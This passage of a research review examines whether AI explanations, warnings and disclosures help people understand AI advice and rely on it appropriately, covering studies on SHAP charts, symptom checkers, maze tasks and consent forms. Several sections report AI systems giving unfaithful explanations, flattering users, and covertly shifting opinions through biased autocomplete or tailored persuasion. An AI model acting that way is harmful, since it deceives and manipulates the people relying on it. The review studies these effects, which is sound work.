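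Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 answers and rated the system from 1 to 5 on its ability to recognize colours, shapes and materials, its understanding of the scene, and its overall competence. If the explanations made the defect visible, people who saw them should have rated colour recognition lower than the other group did, or at least no higher. The table shows the ratings for greyscale images, averaged over the four combinations of system and image collection.

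| Ability | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| General scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

People who saw explanations gave higher ratings for everything, including colour recognition, which the systems had lost. Some of the increase may have been justified, because a system can often still recognize shapes in a greyscale image. The explanations may also have helped people slightly in identifying the problem, since the gap between the ratings for colour and the other abilities was a little wider in the group that read them. But even people who saw only the answers rated colour lowest in most cases, and Sieker and colleagues consider the evidence for this benefit weak.

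The participants were hardly to blame, because the explanations were misleading. One system, asked what season a photograph showed, wrongly answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had not detected any green and had presumably guessed the colour because trees are usually green. A reader who believed this explanation would conclude that the system could detect colours. The experiment therefore shows how unfaithful explanations affect people's understanding, and a faithful explanation might have exposed the defect at once. The systems were also small by current standards, and several used a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so these ratings may not apply to a modern chatbot.

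### Explanations in plain language

Laypeople often find charts of SHAP values confusing, and a language model can explain such charts in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people viewed seven of these charts and images, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. They saw each one with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The explanations raised self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of explainable AI gained the most.

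Nearly all of the increase in trust went together with the increase in felt understanding. However, participants took no test, so they may have become more confident without learning anything. Besides explaining the charts, the texts mentioned any relevant improvements in accuracy, as Truss and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to do. The text about the circuit board reported that such images had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82, which could raise readers' trust whether or not they understood the image.

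Laypeople may also understand a chatbot's explanation of its own answer but wrongly believe that it describes how the chatbot reached that answer. In interviews reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, thought that ChatGPT's answers included somewhat faithful accounts of how it had arrived at them. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

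The results are more encouraging when researchers test how well people can predict a language model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot", which was actually GPT-4, then asked them to predict the robot's answer to a variation of the question. For example, the original might ask whether all birds fly and the variation whether some do. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven variations. People predicted the answers more accurately when they could read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, although the size of the benefit depended on the type of variation.

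Here explanations improved people's scores on tests of understanding, despite the doubts about whether those explanations were faithful. But general-knowledge questions may be an easy case. If a model's explanation is that Aristotle did not use a laptop because laptops are a modern invention, a reader can guess its answer about Plato. An explanation of why it recommends surgery for one patient may be less useful for predicting its recommendation for the next, whose age, tumour and priorities all differ.

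Hong and Roth also had language models make the same predictions. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. Researchers use language models in place of human participants because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can make predictions without using the explanations, so their scores may not show what a person would learn.

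### Patients and symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are apps that ask about a person's complaints and suggest a cause, usually in a chat. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 healthy people in the UK a video of such a chat, which ended with a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease that also causes head pain. Some participants saw an explanation that named the decisive symptoms. Others saw a counterfactual, such as "If you didn't feel sick I'd have suggested you have a tension headache", or a statement that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the diagnosis. The rest saw no explanation.

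Participants' trust and their own ratings of how well they had understood did not differ significantly between types of explanation, or between those who saw an explanation and those who saw none. The disease mattered more, perhaps because people already knew about migraine. Everyone also received general information about the disease and advice on when to see a doctor, which may have satisfied them. The study did not test how well they had understood, and people who are ill might read an explanation more carefully than volunteers watching a video about another person's headache.

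Woodcock and colleagues point out that the makers of a symptom checker want its explanations to make users trust it enough to follow its instructions, while users want the explanations to tell them what is wrong with them. The researchers made up the figure of 8,217 people, for example, and used it for both diseases, although one is far rarer. They chose a large number because smaller ones had made the AI seem less advanced to people in pilot interviews.

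Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, measured both how well people felt they understood and how well they did on a test. They studied robots that prepare drugs for infusions. The AI gave no advice, but patients still had to decide whether to trust it. In one experiment, 130 people imagined needing an infusion prepared by either a pharmacist or a robot. On average, they rated their understanding of the pharmacist at 5.24 out of 7 and of the robot at 4.41. They then answered three factual questions about the process, each with three options. The pharmacist group averaged 1.14 correct answers and the robot group 0.95, both close to the average of 1 expected from guessing. People trusted the pharmacist more. How well they felt they understood accounted for much of this difference, while their test scores accounted for none of it.

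Gong and colleagues also asked people to describe in detail how the drugs are prepared. Afterwards, people's ratings of how well they understood the pharmacist fell from 5.65 to 4.51, while their ratings for the robot stayed at about 3.3. This suggests that they had overestimated their understanding of the pharmacist but not of the robot, as Bonezzi and colleagues' work on human and algorithmic decisions would predict.

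In the last experiment, some participants read an informed consent form about the infusion service, which raised their felt understanding of the robot from 3.72 to 5.19. Their trust increased too. Gong and colleagues did not test whether participants learned anything from the form, but they still recommend that hospitals use such forms. They add that it may be enough to tell patients they can have an explanation if they want one, since this can create an illusion of understanding even in people who never read it. Hospitals that followed this advice could gain patients' trust without improving their actual understanding.

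### Consent forms and other mandatory disclosures

Long before AI, lawmakers relied on disclosure in areas such as mortgages, medical treatment and privacy. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure seldom works. For it to succeed, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies and doctors have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it in their decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think all of these steps tend to fail, especially the last ones.

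Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems of quantity. A single disclosure can contain more than a person can take in, and people receive too many disclosures to study them all, even if each one were short. Simpler language has a limited effect because it does not make a complicated choice simple. They believe lawmakers keep adding disclosures because disclosures look cheap and few people object to them. In their view, people facing an unfamiliar decision mostly want advice and have little use for data.

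Many participants in clinical trials misunderstand what they are told, even though their health is at stake and researchers must inform them in detail. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About 76 per cent of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, but only 53 per cent understood what a placebo was, and 52 per cent that chance determined which treatment they received. Some 55 per cent could name at least one risk of the trial. These figures had not improved in 30 years. They cast doubt on the defence that disclosure will work for patients who face surgery because, unlike users who ignore the fine print of a phone app, they have good reason to pay attention.

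Disclosure therefore works in part. Most people understood that they were free to leave the trial, which is simple and directly concerns what they may do. They understood randomization much less well, which concerns how the trial works. How an AI tool weighs its inputs is probably at least as hard to understand as randomization, and far fewer people have practice explaining it.

### What might help

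*Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) reviewed trials of ways to improve consent. Better forms, such as shorter or simpler ones, significantly raised understanding in 6 of 15 trials, and videos and other multimedia did so in 3 of 12. These results are discouraging for layered notices, which rely on much the same idea and put a short summary first, with the details behind it. Longer conversations with staff improved understanding in 3 of 5 trials. All 5 trials that quizzed people and then corrected their mistakes reported better understanding, although some participants may only have memorized the answers.

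In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85 per cent of the supervised group and 69 per cent of the online group agreed that the test procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. One participant said that a second round would have led to a much better understanding. A quiz can therefore correct overconfidence even if it teaches people little about the model.

Interactive explanations let users change the inputs and watch the output. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that such explanations improved both how well users felt they understood and how well they did when tested. But the table that Chromik and colleagues built was also interactive, and the people who used it did only slightly better than guessing. The online group explored it for less than four minutes on average, although they were allowed ten. Interaction may mainly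 help people who are willing to spend time on it.

Some evidence suggests that examples also help. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that showing people a similar case from the data helped them predict how a model would respond to a changed input. Their participants had taken courses in computer science or statistics, so laypeople might benefit less. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped. A company that chooses between explanations by asking users which they prefer could therefore easily choose a less helpful one.

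Another reply is that the patient doesn't need to understand the tool if her surgeon does. Medicine handles most technology this way, and a surgeon who knows the field can notice an implausible reason that a layperson would accept. But knowing surgery doesn't mean understanding models, and even people who understand models don't always use explanations well. Chromik and colleagues mention a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find faults. The surgeon would also have to tell the patient whatever matters to her choice. The trials of longer conversations suggest this is possible but takes time.

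The strongest reply is that most of these experiments test the wrong kind of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know how to operate the speaker and has no interest in radio waves. The woman with the tumour may only need to know what the tool's recommendation is meant to achieve, how reliable it is and where it goes wrong. Chromik and colleagues asked people to reproduce a model's estimates, which gives us little evidence about whether she could learn that. Sieker and colleagues did ask about one of the system's limits, but their participants had to infer it from wrong answers and misleading explanations. A hospital could tell her directly that the tool is less accurate for patients with blood results like hers.

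A single sentence like this should be much easier to understand than a chart of SHAP values. But consent forms also state a trial's risks in words, and nearly half of the participants could not name any of them. To check that the patient understood, the hospital would have to ask her afterwards which patients the tool is less accurate for and whether she is one of them.

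## Whether explanations help people judge when to follow the AI

The woman with the tumour could pass such a test of understanding and still agree to surgery simply because the AI recommends it. Her understanding helps her decide only if it affects what she does with the advice. Researchers therefore also measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

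Other tests are poor substitutes for measuring how well people decide with a model's help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that asking people to guess the model's output can be misleading. Ratings of trust can mislead too, because people can trust a system highly even when it doesn't deserve it.

### A hundred patients

Suppose a surgeon has a simpler tool that predicts, yes or no, whether each patient's tumour will grow within two years. She sees 100 patients, and the tool is right for 80 of them. She makes the final prediction for each patient herself. Because there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

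At first she follows 70 per cent of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 56 of the 80 right answers and rejects 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right about 62 patients. The hospital then adds explanations, which make the tool more convincing, and she follows 85 per cent of its advice, right and wrong alike. She now accepts 68 right answers but rejects only 3 wrong ones, so she is right about 71 patients. Her accuracy rises by nine points, although she is no better at telling right advice from wrong and catches half as many errors.

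Suppose a different explanation does help her tell right advice from wrong. She still follows 85 per cent of the right advice but only 40 per cent of the wrong advice. She catches 12 errors and is right about 80 patients, the same number as if she had accepted every answer.

| Advice the surgeon follows | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
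| 70% of all advice | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 85% of all advice | 68 | 3 | 71 |
| 85% of right advice, 40% of wrong advice | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| All advice | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of how well people judge the advice. It rises when people follow a good tool more often, and it can be the same for someone who judges the advice and someone who never thinks about it. To do better than she would by always following the tool, the surgeon must reject more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones here, so she must be more than four times as likely to reject any given wrong answer as any given right one. A more accurate tool is harder to improve on by judging case by case. If the tool were right about 98 patients in 100, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

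Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to do it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions. Some counted how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds after seeing its advice, but neither number shows whether they were right to do so. Ten used a finer method, in which people answer first and then see the advice. If the surgeon already expected a tumour to grow and the tool agrees, we can't tell from her final "yes" whether she relied on it. Researchers therefore look at disagreements, counting how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A possible drawback is that people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently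 from people who see it straight away.

### The average effect is close to zero

Haag's pooled experiments suggest that AI advice helps people and that explanations add very little to it. Haag combined results from different tasks by expressing each one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. People who had AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked without support, but only 0.09 better than people who had the advice without an explanation. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences are about five points and one point.

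Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias, which can arise, for example, when researchers assign people to groups improperly or exclude some of them afterwards. In the studies with a high risk of bias, explanations improved performance by 0.28. In those with a low risk, the improvement was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The estimates for particular types of explanation ranged from 0.11 for feature attributions to −0.02 for counterfactuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

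Haag's results varied mostly because of five unusual comparisons. Without them, the results were fairly consistent and the average was still only 0.10. So the near-zero average doesn't seem to come from explanations helping a lot in some settings and doing harm in others.

Haag measured only accuracy, so even the small benefit might come from people following the AI more often, like the surgeon whose score rose from 62 to 71. But some of the people without explanations saw the AI's confidence, which may have made explanations look less useful than they would have compared with a bare answer. To find out whether people became better at judging advice, we need experiments that measure how they respond to right and wrong advice separately.

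### Following wrong advice as well as right

Before Bansal and colleagues' work, many studies seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but the AI in those studies was usually far better at the task than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more would have raised their scores, and letting the AI decide alone would have given the best results.

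Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and tested 1,626 people. In one task, participants decided whether a beer review was positive or negative. People alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than either alone. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

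The exception was book reviews, where people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to a human reader. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations chosen by a person instead of by software, but accuracy did not improve significantly. So the poor quality of automatic explanations can't be the only problem.

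Explanations might be more useful to professionals who can recognize a bad reason, such as the Mount Sinai model's reliance on an X-ray machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They saw predictions from a normal model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older.

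About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the university that ran the study. The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy from the 73.0 per cent they achieved without AI.

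| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who saw a heatmap did slightly better with the biased models than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not prove that heatmaps are useless. Still, clinicians who saw heatmaps did much worse with the biased models than they had without any AI.

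A clinician who sees a heatmap highlight a bone has to infer that the model is reacting to age and that this makes its prediction unreliable. A written warning, such as "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", would have made the problem explicit. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a warning, so their results count against heatmaps more than against informing clinicians about a model's faults.

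Explanations in fluent prose are easier to read, but they can have the same effect as Bansal and colleagues' highlighted words. In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Fewer people outperformed the AI with the more persuasive explanations than with neutral explanations or none.

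### What an explanation adds to a prediction

In most experiments, people see the AI's answer and its explanation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed their minds. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise their answer and rating after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation.

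| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. With only 27 students, Cohen and colleagues could have missed a small benefit. But the same pattern would explain why people often like explanations that don't improve their decisions.

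Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the attitudes behind this. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP feature attributions. The researchers had manipulated some of the car data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback on their answers. On average, the AI led each person to abandon about one right answer and correct only 0.6 wrong ones.

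Participants who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with these attitudes followed more wrong advice. Among participants who viewed the AI's competence and responsibility similarly, however, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help people examine advice while also making them feel less need to.

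This is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, and these did make the AI seem more transparent. But they didn't assign people's attitudes, so the attitudes may not have caused the mistakes. People inclined to go along with a computer may also be inclined to call it clear and competent.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the problem

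Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide how much effort an explanation is worth, so overreliance doesn't simply mean they are bad at using explanations. A user can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or accept it. If checking takes about as much effort as solving, many people will just accept the answer. Their example is an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking every ingredient is about as hard as guessing the total. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

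Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested one. The explanation was a highlighted route to that exit, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, people with explanations followed wrong suggestions about as often as people without them. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with explanations followed wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate. Explanations also reduced this overreliance more when they were easier to check, such as a highlighted route rather than written directions ("left, up, right, up"). People also followed wrong suggestions less often when they earned more for a correct answer.

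These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without added measures that force people to think. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations did not make it much easier to check the AI's answers.

But as well as taking little effort to use, an explanation has to give evidence that the answer is right. Anyone who follows a route through a maze without hitting a wall knows that the exit is correct. The route tells them almost nothing about how the AI works in general, but they can check the answer without understanding the system. The surgeon can read "tumour size +2" in a second and still not know whether the tumour will grow, because a feature attribution describes the model's calculation without proving its conclusion.

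Written arguments can also sometimes help people judge when to follow the AI. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT-5's help. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Students who saw only its answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones, scoring 48.5 per cent overall. Students who also read its reasoning accepted 89.2 per cent of the right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones. They scored 72.5 per cent overall, above the AI's own 60 per cent.

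Here the explanations improved people's judgement of both right and wrong advice, which a general increase in trust could not have done. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, because a student can follow a logical argument and look for a faulty step more easily than they can construct the whole argument alone. Another group read explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared for the same kind of question, and scored only 55.5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues had written an argument of at most two sentences for every option, including the wrong ones. Flaws in these arguments may have been harder to spot than flaws in ChatGPT-5's own attempts to solve the problem.

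The result comes from only 20 students in each group, and those with the best explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 100 students and visual puzzles, and found no significant benefit from explanations over the AI's answer alone. This may be because a verbal argument about shapes is hard to match to the picture. But the two experiments also used different AI models, so we can't be sure that the type of task made the difference.

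In the kidney case, a chatbot could make its factual claims easier to check by linking them to published studies. The surgeon could then see whether the patients in those studies resemble hers. She could not check a prediction this way if it came from a pattern in hospital records that no published study describes.

### Learning when the AI is wrong

People can also learn to judge an adviser by seeing how its advice turns out. Researchers call this information outcome feedback, and most experiments on AI advice leave it out.

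The omission may explain some of the discouraging results in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

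Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended strongly on which was better at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In the same researchers' experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need advice, such as patients who know little about tumours, are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

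Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined whether participants in the same experiments had a chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people did about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were correct. Synergy was clearly negative (−0.31) when people had explanations but no feedback. With both, the estimate was positive (0.3), but the plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48 included zero. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations.

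Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn which explanations indicate a reliable answer. For example, a surgeon might notice that the tool tends to be wrong when it gives age as its main reason, and then trust those predictions less. She would need to see the outcomes to learn this, because the explanations alone don't show which predictions were wrong.

However, the evidence is only correlational. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other known differences between the studies, one at a time, and the results still pointed in the same direction, but this can't rule out the effects of differences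 that nobody recorded.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after every answer whether it was correct, and with the AI's help they outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But those who saw only the AI's confidence did as well as those who also saw explanations. So even if synergy is positive when people have both feedback and explanations, the explanations may not have contributed to it. The figure of −0.31 also does not show that explanations did harm, because it compares people who had AI advice and explanations with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

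Feedback is also much harder to get outside the laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is delayed or unreliable. A surgeon may wait years to see how a patient fares, and after removing a tumour can never find out whether it would have grown. The woman with the tumour chooses only once, so her own result comes too late to help her decide. The hospital could partly make up for this by following up many patients and telling her how often the tool has been right about people like her.

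### From paid volunteers to personal decisions

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Seven studies used a simulated AI. A patient deciding about her own kidney has much more reason to spend five minutes on an explanation than someone who earns a few cents for each correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced overreliance, which suggests that the patient would check the advice more carefully than the study participants did.

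But careful checking helps only if the explanation contains something the user can check that bears on whether the advice is right. Experts have also gained little from some kinds of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone and 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions. When they also saw which parts of each scan had influenced the AI, they reached 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The neurosurgeons in this experiment and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were not treating real patients, so they too had less at stake than usual. Still, carelessness among crowd workers does not account for all the disappointing results.

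More seriously, nearly all these experiments use questions with one correct answer. Haag included only such classification tasks. The results are therefore most relevant to the factual parts of a personal decision, such as whether a tumour will grow or a borrower will repay a loan. If the surgeon relies on her tool for such a prediction, we can count how often she follows it when it is wrong.

The choice between surgery and monitoring also depends on what the patient values. An experiment might treat the option with the longest survival as the correct answer. If she knowingly gives up some chance of surviving ten years so that she can keep looking after her husband, the experiment would record her choice as underreliance, even though she used the information well. It would also record a success if she accepted surgery without noticing that the tool had not accounted for her husband.

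For such decisions, advice is right only if it suits the person's own priorities. Researchers could come closer to testing this by asking people what matters most to them before showing them a recommendation, then counting how often they accept advice that conflicts with their answers. But researchers could not tell from the count alone whether people had simply adopted the tool's goal or had sincerely changed their minds.

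## Whether knowing about an AI's influence protects a person from it

An informed choice must be intentional, well understood and free from controlling influence. Disclosure might help with the last condition as well as with understanding, because people who know that something is influencing them can make allowances for it. But a person who is informed of an influence may not notice it at work in her own thinking, and even if she does, she may not be able to resist it by setting its effect aside when she wants to.

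Suppose the woman with the kidney tumour discusses her decision with a chatbot whose start page warns that it tends to agree with its users. She reads the warning, so she has been informed of the influence. The chatbot then tells her that leaning towards surgery is wise and brave. If she takes this as a fair assessment of her case, she has not noticed the influence. If she recognizes the flattery but still becomes more confident about surgery than the facts justify, she has noticed the influence but not resisted it.

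### Warnings about bias and flattery

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University asked people to write short essays in a word processor that suggested how to continue their sentences. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments, which involved 2,582 people, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, these people ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words shifted.

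About three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to be influenced less if they knew about the bias, and tested this in the other experiment. They recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some learned before writing that the AI was biased, and others learned immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift towards the AI's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

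The researchers do not know why writing with biased suggestions changes people's minds. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may be fresher in their memory. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to the suggestions as people typed. The experiments measured only short-term changes, which may have faded within days.

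*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever the user had done. One group saw no label, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The warnings stayed on the screen for the whole conversation.

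The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to apologize or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI without reducing its influence. The difference between these two effects may be smaller than this suggests, because the warnings had small effects even on people's opinion of the chatbot, lowering the various ratings of trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. They reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the warning, and the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about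 0.2. The warnings may therefore have protected people slightly, but they clearly did not protect them well.

This may be partly because the warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt. If flattery works through this feeling, someone can learn that the chatbot is not objective and still be just as susceptible to its flattery. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

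### Noticing an influence and following it anyway

In the essay experiments, most people never noticed that the AI was influencing them, so they could not try to resist it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did notice the influence. In it, 240 people ranked three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally promising, so that any of the six possible rankings would be reasonable. They assigned the AI one of these rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant had chosen.

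The AI gave all participants the same evidence and the same kind of recommendation, but for half of them it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and circumstances. These participants recognized the tailoring and said they felt more influenced. Still, 59 per cent of them reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 per cent of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. They did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy.

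This shows that noticing an influence does not automatically cancel it, but not that people were unable to resist. Nobody asked them to try, and they had little to lose by agreeing because the stocks were about equally good. A patient who noticed that a chatbot was appealing to her sense of duty to her husband might be more careful.

An explanation might help people resist bad advice by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl looked for evidence of this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Their participants judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to save five people. Each participant first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing the stranger, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a "moral advisor". Some versions of the advice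 included a supporting argument, and others gave only the recommendation.

The results come from 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push the stranger.

| Stated source of the advice | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
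| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

People's judgements depended heavily on which advice they had read but hardly at all on whether it came with an argument, although they found advice with an argument more plausible. They regarded ChatGPT as less of a moral authority than the moral advisor, yet followed it about as often. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any way out of an unpleasant dilemma and look for a justification afterwards.

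That may be true of this dilemma but not of advice in general. The researchers chose it because earlier work had shown that advice affects it unusually strongly. No lives depended on the participants' choices. The arguments were only a few sentences long and came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, so better ones might have had more effect. But everyone in the ChatGPT groups knew that the advice came from a chatbot, and knowing this did not make them noticeably more independent.

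### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

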